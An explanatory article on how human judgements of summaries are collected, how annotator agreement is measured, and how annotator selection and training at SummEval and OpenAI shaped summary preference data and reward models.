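# Whose judgement defines a good summary: annotator identity and disagreement in summary preference data

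## How people's judgements of summaries are collected, and how agreement is measured

Automatic summarisation is the task of shortening a text by computer while keeping what matters in it. Developers rely on human annotators to judge the results. Annotators read a text and some summaries of it, then record which summary is better or how good each one is. These judgements, called summary preference data, are used to test and train summarisers. Annotators often disagree. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched a series of summarisation evaluations in 2001, and within a few years Harman and Over, in *The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation*, described variation in human judgement as unavoidable and as a critical, unsolved problem.

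Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, print a short post from the discussion site Reddit on which careful readers could easily part ways. A 20-year-old man has his first ever date the next day, with a girl he met at a festival. They will cycle for half an hour to the beach, the weather is not good enough for swimming, he is nervous, and he wants tips. Here are two possible summaries, made up for this example:

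- *First date tomorrow, at the beach. What should I bring, and what should we do?*
- *First ever date tomorrow, with a girl I met at a festival. We're cycling to the beach, it's no weather for swimming, and I'm nervous. What should I bring, and what should we do there?*

Neither summary contains a mistake. The first is better for someone scanning a page of posts for one worth opening. Someone who means to answer from the summary alone needs the second, because it mentions the bicycle, which limits what the poster can carry, and the weather, which rules out the obvious activity. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown designed the scoring method in *The Pyramid Method* around the fact that summaries with different content can be equally good. Stiennon and colleagues concede that the balance between length and coverage is an arbitrary decision.

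### Choosing and rating

Annotators judge summaries in two main ways. In a comparison, they see two summaries of the same text and pick the better one. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators mark their preference on a nine-point scale, from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other. Before reading the original post, the annotators also wrote down what they took each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss.

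In a rating task, the annotator scores one summary at a time on named scales. The same project used seven-point scales for coherence (how easy the summary is to read on its own), accuracy, coverage and overall quality, with written descriptions of what earns a 1, a 4 and a 7. Some of the rules are precise. For example, any statement absent from the post, however small, caps accuracy at 5. Other rules require more judgement. A coverage score of 4 means that at least one important piece of information is missing, but the annotator has to decide whether the bicycle is important.

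Scales with the same name can also measure different things. In *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024) found that one study of factual consistency asked whether a summary reproduced all facts accurately, while another excluded personal and social statements, so the same summary could pass one test and fail the other.

Researchers generally expect comparisons to produce more agreement than ratings, but a comparison combines every quality into one choice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), a regression of overall scores for model outputs on ten types of error gave factual errors far less weight than refusals to answer, so a single preference score can hide a factual failure that a separate scale would expose. Dai and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators scored summaries without seeing the source text.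 Those scores correlated at 0.93 with scores for how well the summaries covered the source. Annotators seem to reward something in the prose itself, whatever quality they are asked to rate.

### From comparisons to a reward model

A reward model is a program that reads a text $x$ and a summary $y$ and outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. To learn it from choices, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

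$$P(y_a \succ y_b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_a) - r(x,y_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers summary $a$ to summary $b$. It depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for $a$ gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%.

Training then minimises a loss. For each comparison, with $y_w$ the summary the annotator chose and $y_l$ the other, the loss is

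$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the model gave the chosen summary a 73% chance, and 1.31 if it gave it only 27%, in which case training shifts the scores further. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the finished reward model to train the summariser. The summariser writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring summaries more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

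The formula includes the text, the two summaries and the choice, but not who made the choice. Suppose ten annotators compare the two beach summaries and seven pick the longer one. The average loss is lowest when the model predicts a 70% chance of the longer one being picked, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.85. The lead would be the same whether all ten had identical tastes and each picked the longer summary seven times in ten, or seven always wanted detail and three never did. If the project first reduces the ten votes to a majority label, the single answer that won, the three dissenting votes are discarded and the loss keeps falling as the lead grows.

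It is unusual to have ten votes on a pair. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgement per comparison, and a reward model trained on single judgements has to infer disagreement from other, similar pairs, which it may fail to do. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Bradley-Terry models on two sets of preferences between chatbot answers, using either the majority labels or every annotator's label. With both methods, the models favoured one answer about as strongly on pairs where annotators had disagreed as on pairs where they had agreed.

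### Agreement rate, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure is the agreement rate: the share of items on which two people make the same choice. With two options, coin-flippers reach 50%, so statisticians prefer measures that subtract the agreement chance would produce. Cohen's kappa does this for two annotators:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement rate, and $P_e$ is the rate expected if each annotator chose each option as often as they actually did, but without regard to the item. Suppose two annotators each compare 100 pairs of summaries, shown side by side in random order, and make the same choice on 75. One picks the left-hand summary 50 times and the other 51 times, so $P_e = 0.50 \times 0.51 + 0.50 \times 0.49 = 0.5$. Kappa is then $(0.75-0.5)/(1-0.5) = 0.5$, which means their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

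That figure depends on how the researcher labels the choices. Suppose the researcher instead records the same choices as "longer" or "shorter", and one annotator chose the longer summary 80 times and the other 85. Expected agreement rises to $0.80 \times 0.85 + 0.20 \times 0.15 = 0.71$, and kappa falls to 0.14. Kappa falls because this calculation attributes the annotators' shared preference for longer summaries to chance, whereas the first counted it as agreement beyond chance.

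Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups of annotators. For each item, it uses the share of annotator pairs who gave the same answer. With three annotators, this share is 1 if all three agree and one third if they split two to one. Fleiss' kappa averages these shares over all items and corrects for chance using the overall frequency of each answer. It requires the same number of judgements on every item.

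Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same scores were assigned to items at random. Alpha can be calculated even when some judgements are missing, and the researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two answers. For unordered categories, any mismatch counts as 1. For rating scales, the usual choice is the squared difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16.

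This choice can transform the result. Suppose two annotators rate ten summaries for coherence from 1 to 5:

| Summary | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Second annotator | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

They match on five and differ by a single point on the rest. Fleiss' kappa, which treats a near miss like any other mismatch, is 0.37. Alpha is 0.87 with squared differences but 0.40 when every mismatch counts as 1, so nearly all the gain over kappa comes from the credit for near misses. The effect also appears in real data. Three of the researchers in Zhang and colleagues' study labelled the reasons behind disputed preferences, with several reasons allowed per pair. Their agreement was 0.59 by a kappa that counted only identical sets of reasons as matches and 0.68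 by an alpha that gave credit for overlap.

Kappa on choices therefore cannot be compared with alpha on ratings to show which task people agreed on more. Verbal grades such as "moderate" or "substantial" do not help much, because no set of thresholds is generally accepted, as James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus*. James also asks for confidence intervals, which matter because sampling error alone puts kappa anywhere between about 0.33 and 0.67 in the example of 100 pairs.

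### Four causes of disagreement

None of these statistics shows why annotators disagree. An annotator may have been careless or made an honest mistake. The two summaries may be almost equally good, or the instructions may not specify what to reward. Annotators may also consistently want different things from a summary. These causes need different remedies. Better quality control helps with carelessness and mistakes, but it would do harm if it removed people for what they want from a summary.

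Errors are the easiest to look for, because annotators can often spot their own. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, explained each label, and later reviewed the explanations. They found errors of their own in 188 of 500 items (37.6%). The researchers had picked items with a history of disagreement, so this figure doesn't indicate the usual error rate, but it shows that disputed items are not all matters of opinion.

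Researchers can identify near-ties by asking annotators how strongly they prefer one option and then having them judge again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 choices between chatbot answers after three days, without seeing their earlier picks. They chose the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". This gap is in the expected direction but could be due to chance, since the "slightly better" group had only 29 choices. When someone reverses a "much better" judgement, inattention or a change of mind is a more likely explanation than a near-tie.

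The effect of unclear instructions is harder to isolate. Stiennon and colleagues gave annotators six qualities to weigh, in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, and told them there were no firm rules for trading one off against another. Two people could follow that guidance faithfully and still choose different summaries. Zhang and colleagues attributed 20% to 22% of the disputed pairs in their two datasets to requests that had more than one valid reading.

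In Zhang and colleagues' count, the most common source of disagreement was length and level of detail, at 38% and 44%, against 14% and 24% for errors in the answers. (A pair could have several causes.) Differing tastes may explain this, since Dai and colleagues cite work in which annotators asked simply to rank summaries showed consistent preferences of their own, for instance about length. But Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes from the disputed texts, and a disagreement over length in a single judgement might reflect either a lasting preference or a momentary one.

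Asking the same person to repeat judgements can help separate inconsistency from differences in taste. If two annotators have the same probability of choosing each summary, they will match each other, on average, as often as each matches their own earlier choices. So if annotators repeat their own choices 68% of the time, 68% agreement between them can be explained without any difference in taste. Agreement between annotators suggests a stable difference between them only if it is lower than their agreement with themselves.

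Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, measured how often annotators agree with themselves and with each other. Sixteen people labelled 50 contested items in each of four language tasks, none of them summarisation, and repeated the work two weeks later. They matched their own earlier labels 74.2% of the time and each other's 66.7%. Most of the disagreement between people was therefore no greater than one person's inconsistency over time, which left about 7.5 points for lasting differences between people. The researchers also hoped that high self-agreement with low mutual agreement would indicate subjective items, and that low agreement on both would indicate ambiguity or poor work. To check this, experts sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but these categories did not track the agreement scores, and the experts barely agreed on how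 to sort the items.

For summaries, the official US evaluations produced repeat ratings by accident. Teams often entered two versions of a system, which sometimes produced identical summaries, and one assessor would score both without being told. In *Assessing the Effect of Inconsistent Assessors on Summarization Evaluation*, Owczarzak, Rankel and colleagues (2012) used these scores to calculate alpha for each assessor's agreement with themselves. Among seven assessors in 2011, alpha ranged from 0.49 to 0.93 for how well a summary met the request, and from 0.52 to 0.87 for readability. Some people are much more consistent than others, so a project needs repeat ratings from every annotator to measure each one's consistency, not just the average.

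When many people judge the same items, and each judges many, a statistical model can estimate how much of the variation comes from the items, how much from each person's lasting habits and how much from particular pairings of people. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) does this, and in its case study some pairs of annotators agreed or disagreed with each other more regularly than random error would produce. Such estimates are impossible with one judgement per item and no annotator identifiers. Identifiers are more useful here than demographic labels because, as Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of work on annotator disagreement, group membership does not uniformly predict how an individual will judge.

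Even a perfectly stable difference between annotators may come from the instructions, since an annotator who misreads "concise" will misread it every time. One test is to rewrite the instructions, or let the annotators talk, and see whether the difference disappears. Among Stiennon and colleagues' own researchers, agreement ran from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% where they had discussed the cases. Discussion can clear up a misunderstanding, but it can also lead one side to accept a ruling it still disagrees with. James notes more generally that biased or oversimplified guidelines can yield high agreement. For example, annotators who are all told to prefer the shorter summary will agree on which one to choose, even if some of them still want the details it leaves out.

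## SummEval: crowd workers and experts rate the same news summaries

Discussion also raised agreement between annotators in SummEval, a set of ratings that researchers have used since 2020 to test automatic measures of summary quality. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected the ratings from crowd workers and experts, who scored the same summaries under the same instructions. The figures support a weaker conclusion than the one later researchers have cited them for, that only experts can do this work reliably.

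The summaries came from 16 systems, each of which had summarised the same 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Five crowd workers and three experts rated every summary, 12,800 sets of ratings in all. The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and needed at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97%. The experts had all written about summarisation, two of them in papers for academic conferences and the third in an undergraduate thesis. Everyone had the article in front of them and scored its summaries from 1 to 5 on four scales:

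- **Coherence:** do the sentences build into an organised whole?
- **Consistency:** does the article support every statement in the summary?
- **Fluency:** is each sentence well written and grammatical?
- **Relevance:** does the summary contain the important information and nothing else?

On a first reading, alpha was 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts, so the experts agreed less with one another. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 after they went back over their disagreements. The crowd workers had no second round, so comparing 0.71 with 0.49 doesn't show that experts are more reliable.

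### What happened between the rounds

Fabbri and colleagues asked the three experts to recheck scores that differed by more than two points. If two of the experts were within a point of each other, only the third rechecked; otherwise, all three did. The researchers let them see each other's first-round scores and encouraged them to discuss contested summaries. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this could pull scores towards the first-round average, and say they urged the experts to remain critical.

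Alpha for rating scales squares the gap between two scores, so the rule targeted the disagreements that lower alpha most. Suppose the experts give a summary 5, 5 and 2. The squared gaps between the three pairs of scores add up to 18. If the third expert changes the 2 to a 4 on review, the total falls to 2. Alpha can therefore rise a lot even when experts revise only a small share of their scores.

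Some of the revisions presumably corrected mistakes, such as overlooking an invented fact. Others may have been concessions by an expert who still thought the summary had picked the wrong details, but these would raise alpha by the same amount.

After the second round, the experts still disagreed most about relevance and coherence, which Fabbri and colleagues attribute to the subjective nature of these scales. That fits the idea that a second look settles questions of fact more easily than questions of taste. Another possible explanation is that the experts had little room to disagree about consistency and fluency, since most systems averaged above 4.6 on both in their final scores. Averages for relevance and coherence were lower and more spread out.

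A German study, *Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization* (Iskender, Polzehl and Möller, 2021), reports its experts' agreement before and after discussion in more detail. The experts were two master's students in linguistics, hired to rate 50 summaries of threads from a telecommunications company's customer forum. They initially gave the same score for overall quality 54% of the time, with a kappa of 0.23. After they met to discuss their disagreements, they matched on 82%, with a kappa of 0.64.

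The same two experts later rated 27 more summaries from the same forum. A program produced these summaries, while crowd workers had put together the first batch. Before meeting to discuss the new ratings, the experts agreed on only 22%, with a kappa of −0.04, slightly worse than chance. This suggests that the earlier meetings had not given them a shared standard for overall quality. After another set of meetings, they agreed on 85%, with a kappa of 0.72.

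So whatever the experts had agreed on in the first meetings did not carry over to a different kind of summary. Iskender and colleagues suggest that even experts find unnatural machine text hard to rate, and that they could easily agree on scores once they talked because the program kept repeating the same faults. The researchers warn that such meetings tend to make ratings converge, but still recommend them as necessary for reliable expert evaluation. But agreement after a meeting is weak evidence of reliability. A better test is whether the same people agree when they rate new summaries separately, and SummEval's 0.71 comes from summaries its experts had already revisited.

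### Whether the experts judged better

Agreement aside, there are good reasons to trust the experts on some of the scales. Fabbri and colleagues print three summaries of a story about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover. One is clean and accurate. Another garbles the facts, with the incident "caught on a manhole cover". The third is accurate but has it caught on "camera camera camera". The table gives the average expert score, then the average crowd score.

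| Summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean and accurate | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 |
| Garbled facts | 2.7 / 3.2 | 2.0 / 3.4 | 4.7 / 3.4 | 3.7 / 4.0 |
| Repeated words | 3.3 / 3.0 | 5.0 / 3.2 | 1.7 / 2.8 | 4.3 / 3.2 |

The experts marked down the garbled summary for consistency and the repetitive one for fluency. The crowd workers gave scores between 2.8 and 4.0 throughout and hardly distinguished one scale from another. In another example, a summary ended by inviting readers to click for more Manchester United news. The crowd workers gave it 4.4 for relevance, and the experts gave it 2.3.

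The researchers chose these examples, but across the whole dataset the correlation between average crowd scores and average expert scores was close to zero. The crowd workers seem to have agreed with each other about something other than what the experts were scoring. Their alpha was 0.49, and random clicking would have given an alpha near 0. The small number of workers doesn't explain the low correlation either, because with that alpha the average of five people's scores should be fairly stable, with a reliability of roughly 0.8 by the usual formula.

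An older experiment suggests it might have been readability. In *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, Gillick and Liu (2010) paid Mechanical Turk workers to score summaries from eight systems that experts had already scored in the official US evaluation of 2009. One system was a simple baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. Both groups gave it the highest marks for language, but the experts ranked it sixth for overall quality, while the workers narrowly ranked it first. Gillick and Liu concluded that non-experts have trouble separating what a summary covers from how well it reads.

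However, the workers never saw the articles. They had two expert-written summaries for comparison, and Gillick and Liu warned them that they would reject work that strayed from other people's average scores. Even with that incentive to conform, two workers scoring the same summary differed by an average of 2.4 points on a ten-point scale. The experts were also somewhat inconsistent. In 226 cases where two systems had submitted identical summaries, the same expert gave both the same overall score only 53% of the time, though the two scores never differed by more than two points.

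In contrast, Iskender and colleagues found that ratings from 24 crowd workers per summary correlated moderately to very strongly with the experts' ratings, depending on the scale. The number of workers was part of the reason. When the researchers drew three workers at random for each summary and compared their ratings with an earlier crowd's, the correlation ranged from about 0.2 to 0.75 across draws. Two random groups of 12 correlated at 0.87 on average for overall quality. The choice of summaries also helped, because the researchers had picked 50 that ranged evenly from very bad to very good, and any two groups of attentive people will broadly agree when quality varies that much.

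They also question whether experts are always the right judges, and argue that ordinary users should evaluate a summariser meant for ordinary users. If those users care more about readability than researchers do, the crowd's ranking of Gillick and Liu's baseline partly reflects what readers want. (Other researchers go further and argue that variation among lay annotators reflects social differences.) This defence works for relevance and overall quality, but not for consistency, where the crowd workers in SummEval missed that a summary was wrong.

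### Planted errors have right answers

The strongest evidence for selecting annotators comes from tasks in which the researchers know the answer. In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) altered half of the clauses in summaries of science fiction stories, by negating them or swapping a name, and asked people whether the story supported each clause. Mechanical Turk workers with the "Master's" qualification were right 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience, hired through Upwork, were right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71.

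In a task like this, accurate annotators will agree even without discussion. If two people are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will give the same answer on 82% of clauses, a kappa of 0.64. At 62% accuracy, they will match on 53%, a kappa of 0.06. The observed figures are only slightly higher, so the freelancers' accuracy is enough to explain their agreement.

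The stories in this collection average over 5,000 words, so the test may have measured willingness to read as much as skill. That distinction matters little to someone hiring annotators to check facts. A more serious limitation is that the test cannot identify good judges of importance. Krishna and colleagues note in their limitations that the importance of a given piece of a summary depends partly on the reader. Nobody can plant an error of importance in the beach-date summaries, because readers disagree about whether the poster's bicycle matters.

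Researchers can select annotators for agreement itself. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) tested 200 experienced Mechanical Turk workers by having them judge three summaries on six qualities, including whether each summary captured the most important information. The researchers scored the test against their own answers. Only 26 workers passed, and 12 of those finished about an hour of further work, rating 40 summaries from 1 to 10 for importance of content.

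The twelve had an alpha of 0.40, and the best-matched pair had a kappa of 0.55. Among three researchers who did the same task, the best pair's kappa was only 0.27. Comparing best pairs favours the workers, since twelve people form 66 pairs and three people form only three. Still, the twelve agreed far more than unselected workers. In a follow-up task, annotators scored how much of one summary's information also appeared in another. The eight of the twelve who completed it had an alpha of 0.53, against 0.08 for 276 workers who had not gone through the selection.

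The researchers then checked a sample of 50 questions from this task against expert judgements. The selected workers' scores had a correlation of 0.03 with the experts', with a confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be anything from strongly negative to strongly positive. OpenAI's GPT-4 model did much better on the same questions, at 0.83, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.96. The selection procedure had found workers who agreed with each other, but there was no evidence that this made their answers correct, even on a question about overlap, which leaves little room for taste.

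Screening annotators creates another problem when they rate importance. A worker who reads carefully but has different priorities from the researchers fails the same test as one who clicks at random. The more strictly a project screens for agreement on importance, the more its annotators' consensus reflects the priorities of whoever wrote the answer key.

### Asking a narrower question

Another way to get agreement is to keep the annotators and change what they are asked. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, broke a human-written reference summary into short facts, which they called Atomic Content Units. For each unit, crowd workers answered yes or no: is this fact in the system's summary? A summary's score is the share of units it contains:

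$$f = \frac{\text{units found in the summary}}{\text{units in the reference}}$$

A second version of the score penalises summaries that are longer than the reference.

Alpha was 0.76. When the researchers had workers from the same pool rate summaries from 1 to 5 for how well they covered the article's important points, alpha was only 0.22. The two alphas are not strictly comparable because the scales differ. But the workers agreed well enough when the question was narrow, and a gap this large counts against the view that crowd workers disagree mainly because they are careless.

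Krishna and colleagues did something similar for factual accuracy. When annotators judged story summaries clause by clause instead of scoring each as a whole, the typical spread between annotators' scores fell from 18.5 points to 6.8 on a 100-point scale. Part of that drop is arithmetic, because an average of many yes-or-no answers varies less than a single overall score. Different people also did the two tasks. But clause-by-clause checking still answers the original question, because a summary is faithful if its clauses are.

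Atomic Content Units move the judgement about importance from the annotators to the person who wrote the reference. With the two summaries of the beach date, the workers could agree perfectly whichever one is the reference, but the scores would change. If the longer one is the reference, the bicycle and the weather become units, and the shorter summary loses marks for leaving them out. If the shorter one is the reference, both summaries contain every unit and get full marks before the length penalty, which lowers the longer one's score.

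Liu and colleagues accept that writing the units is somewhat subjective, but argue that this should not bias comparisons because every system is scored against the same units. Their argument holds for how finely someone splits the facts, but is less convincing for the choice of facts, because a system that shares the reference writer's priorities will score higher. Their references also came from the CNN and Daily Mail collection. SummEval's experts had rated that collection's references below several systems for relevance, with an average of 3.77, and found that many contained links or plugs for other articles. Liu and colleagues used one reference and weighted every unit equally, whereas the Pyramid Method, from which their protocol descends, drew on several references and gave more weight to content that appeared in more of them.

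*QAPyramid* (2024) also objects that content units have no workable definition, so different people split the same reference differently, and another team may not be able to reproduce the scores. The workers' alpha of 0.76 does not measure this variation, because they all checked the same list.

The scores also measured something different from the ordinary ratings. Across 12 systems, the length-adjusted unit scores had a correlation of −0.09 with the workers' ratings of how well summaries covered the article. Dai and colleagues note that these ratings closely tracked scores given without sight of the article. Liu and colleagues examined four annotators more closely, with about 20 examples each. An annotator's rating of a summary against its article had a correlation of 0.40 with the same person's rating without the article, but only 0.19 with other people's ratings against the article. Four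 people are too few to settle anything, but lasting personal taste would produce this pattern. Atomic Content Units keep such tastes out of the scores, which helps in testing whether a system reproduces a specified set of facts but not in finding out which summaries people prefer.

### More annotators instead of more agreement

Annotators may not need to agree much if the aim is only to rank systems. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) had crowd workers judge summaries of 100 news articles from four systems, along with the human-written references. For both coherence and repetition, they ran one study with ratings and one with rankings, using 60 annotators per study. Agreement on individual summaries was low (alpha between 0.18 and 0.43). But when they repeatedly split the judgements into two halves with no annotators or articles in common, the systems' average scores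 in the two halves correlated at 0.91 to 0.98.

The two results are compatible because averaging over enough annotators cancels out individual quirks, such as harsh or generous scoring or a liking for a particular system's style. The average is therefore stable even though any two annotators often disagree about a given summary.

A project with a fixed budget should therefore spread its judgements over many articles. Most projects collect several judgements of each summary, which helps if they need a dependable score for that summary. Steen and Markert compared this with giving each annotator different articles, so that each summary gets one judgement and the same money covers more articles. For ranking systems, the second design was always at least as reliable, usually more so, and had more power to detect real differences.

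Using very few annotators can also make equally good systems appear to differ in quality. Steen and Markert simulated studies in which the systems were equally good on average, but annotators differed in how harshly they scored and which systems they preferred. When three annotators judged all the summaries of 100 articles, common statistical tests found a significant difference between systems in about 40% of trials, where the error rate should have been 5%. The tests treated each judgement as independent, so three people's preferences showed up as differences between the systems. Better statistical models account for these preferences, but they can't make up for having so few annotators.

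SummEval's expert ratings have the same layout, with three people rating the summaries of all 100 articles. The simulation's 40% is not an estimate of SummEval's own error rate, because the simulation used the variability of crowd workers, and experts may well differ less in what they like. But three people's shared preferences can still look like differences in quality, and discussion between them makes this harder to detect.

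Steen and Markert's preferred design also has a drawback for studying disagreement, because it collects only one judgement per summary. An average over many annotators can be very stable and still hide a minority who consistently want something else.

### Three experts as a yardstick

Developers still check automatic judges, mostly language models prompted to score text, against SummEval's expert ratings. They treat a high correlation with those ratings as evidence that a judge can stand in for human raters. Researchers at Google have also used the ratings to test reward models.

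By 2023, Liu and colleagues had reason to doubt this. They took language-model judges that had done well on SummEval and tested them against Atomic Content Unit scores for summaries of news articles from the same collection. The best judge, which used GPT-4, had a rank correlation of 0.27 with the human scores for individual summaries. ROUGE, a much older measure that counts words shared with a reference summary, reached 0.47. The comparison favoured ROUGE, since the units come from the same reference. But the ranking reversed because the human standard had changed, and both standards came from careful annotation with an alpha above 0.7.

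Those models are long out of date, and newer ones may do better on both tests, but their results will still depend on whose ratings they have to match. If two experts persuaded a third to raise a low relevance score in 2020, a model that gives the original low score is still marked down for it today.

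## How OpenAI trained its annotators to agree with its researchers

SummEval's experts had to settle their disagreements. In 2020, OpenAI's annotators instead had to agree with the company's own researchers. Their work produced the TL;DR comparisons, a public set of 64,832 judgements of summaries of Reddit posts. (Reddit users call a short summary of their own post a TL;DR, for "too long; didn't read".) Google researchers later used the set to test whether disputed comparisons are worth training on, and others have fitted reward models to its individual annotators. The disagreements in this dataset are therefore among people whom OpenAI had trained, and partly selected, to judge as its researchers did. OpenAI adopted this policy after a failure the year before.

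### Annotators who rewarded copying

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, its language model at the time, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had annotators from the labelling company Scale AI read a text, look at four summaries of it and pick the best. Two of the researchers later judged a sample of the same items. On Reddit posts, a researcher and an annotator picked the same summary 38% of the time, when picking at random would give 25%. Two annotators matched on 46%, and two researchers on 61%. (In the body of the paper, the researchers give 46% as their agreement with annotators on Reddit posts, but their detailed table assigns that figure to pairs of annotators.)

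The annotators seem to have shared a standard that the researchers did not hold, although the 38% has a margin of error of five points. Part of that standard was a preference for copied text. The finished summariser copied whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time, and from news articles 98% of the time. Annotators preferred its Reddit summaries to the posters' own 96% of the time. They liked a program that copied the first three sentences of the post just as much.

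OpenAI's blog post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) says annotators took a shortcut because they wanted to work quickly, and it is quick to check whether a sentence appears in the original. But the instructions also favoured copying. The only flaw they named was information absent from the text, and they did not mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each system, they found 26 accurate from the copying model and only 8 from a model trained on human-written summaries. A conscientious annotator who followed the accuracy rule could therefore have chosen copies too, so the low agreement with researchers doesn't show how many annotators were careless.

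Scale's quality control was unlikely to catch the problem. A few trusted annotators judged a large set of items, and the items that several of them agreed on became hidden test questions for everyone else. Scale dropped freelancers who did badly on them. It sometimes compared answers with the researchers' own, but it mostly checked whether annotators agreed with each other, and they could all share the same bad habit. The researchers also wanted labels back within about half an hour, so that the model could keep learning as it trained. By the time anyone spotted a poor annotator, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices.

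### The 2020 procedure

For the next project, Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as producing short summaries that are "as good as possible, according to our judgments". They hired annotators because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. Under this definition the annotator stands in for a researcher, and any disagreement with the researchers counts as a mistake.

The procedure became stricter as the project went on, but it generally ran as follows:

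1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves. They hired a few annotators to do the same, discussed the disagreements, and then wrote instructions for a larger group.
2. New annotators did paid training on a shared set of comparisons. On some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen, and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on.
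3. Annotators then worked through large batches. Most comparisons went to one person, but 10% to 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool. The researchers used these to measure agreement between annotators, and could show them the cases on which they had differed.
4. From time to time the researchers judged some comparisons again, to measure each annotator's agreement with them.
5. They kept good annotators for the whole project and fired the weakest.

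OpenAI hired about 80 contractors in all, according to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, its blog post about the project. The company paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, which weakened the incentive to take shortcuts. Annotators could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and talk through disagreements with the researchers on video calls. Working in batches also gave the researchers time to find problems before training on the results.

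The six qualities that annotators had to weigh were, in descending order of importance, essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. The instructions described trading one off against another as "something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website". The researchers gave that feedback, so annotators learned how much each quality should count, which was the most debatable part of the task, by seeing what the researchers preferred.

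Even trained annotators could still disagree. Stiennon and colleagues print a post by a woman who is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was 14, and she worries about breaking down in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary mentions doubts about trying on dresses and about whether her bridal party can get things done. The researchers call it inaccurate, since she never says she doubts whether to try on dresses. The other mentions only the fear of crying and causing offence, which is accurate but misses the gist of the post. Four annotators chose the first and three the second. The ranking puts essence above accuracy, which favours the first summary, but an annotator could refuse to reward a false statement without misreading the instructions.

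The researchers picked this example to show the trade-off, so it is weak evidence of how common such splits are. But if OpenAI had asked only one of the seven, as it did for most comparisons, the dataset would contain a clear win for whichever summary that person preferred, with no sign of the disagreement. A vote among three of them would still have produced a win for the second summary more than a third of the time.

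The researchers also watched for drift, a gradual change in what annotators rewarded. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of a model trained to imitate them. If annotators began to prefer one kind more often than before, their criteria had probably shifted. How often they preferred each kind stayed roughly constant. This check can't reveal a preference that annotators had from the start.

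For each annotator, the researchers also estimated how confident a choice had to be before it would match their own 80% of the time. They used only choices above that threshold to decide which reward model was best.

### What the agreement rates cover

Stiennon and colleagues report several agreement rates for different sets of comparisons. All of them leave out cases where someone had no preference, which probably makes the rates somewhat higher.

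| Comparisons | Annotator and researcher | Two annotators | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of summaries from one small model | 77% | 69% | 73% |
| Training data | 73% (estimate) | 72% | not given |
| Final tests against human-written summaries | 73% | 73% | not given |

In the best-known result, annotators agreed with researchers (77%) more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%). This result comes from the first row, a subset the researchers chose because they had labelled more of it than of any other.

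This was a large improvement on 2019. Two people are more likely to agree by chance when choosing between two summaries than among four, so the agreement rates need a correction for chance, such as kappa. With that correction, agreement between annotators and researchers rises from 0.17 to 0.54, while the researchers' agreement with each other hardly changes, from 0.48 to 0.46. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but it suggests that the annotators had moved towards the researchers and that the task remained about as contentious.

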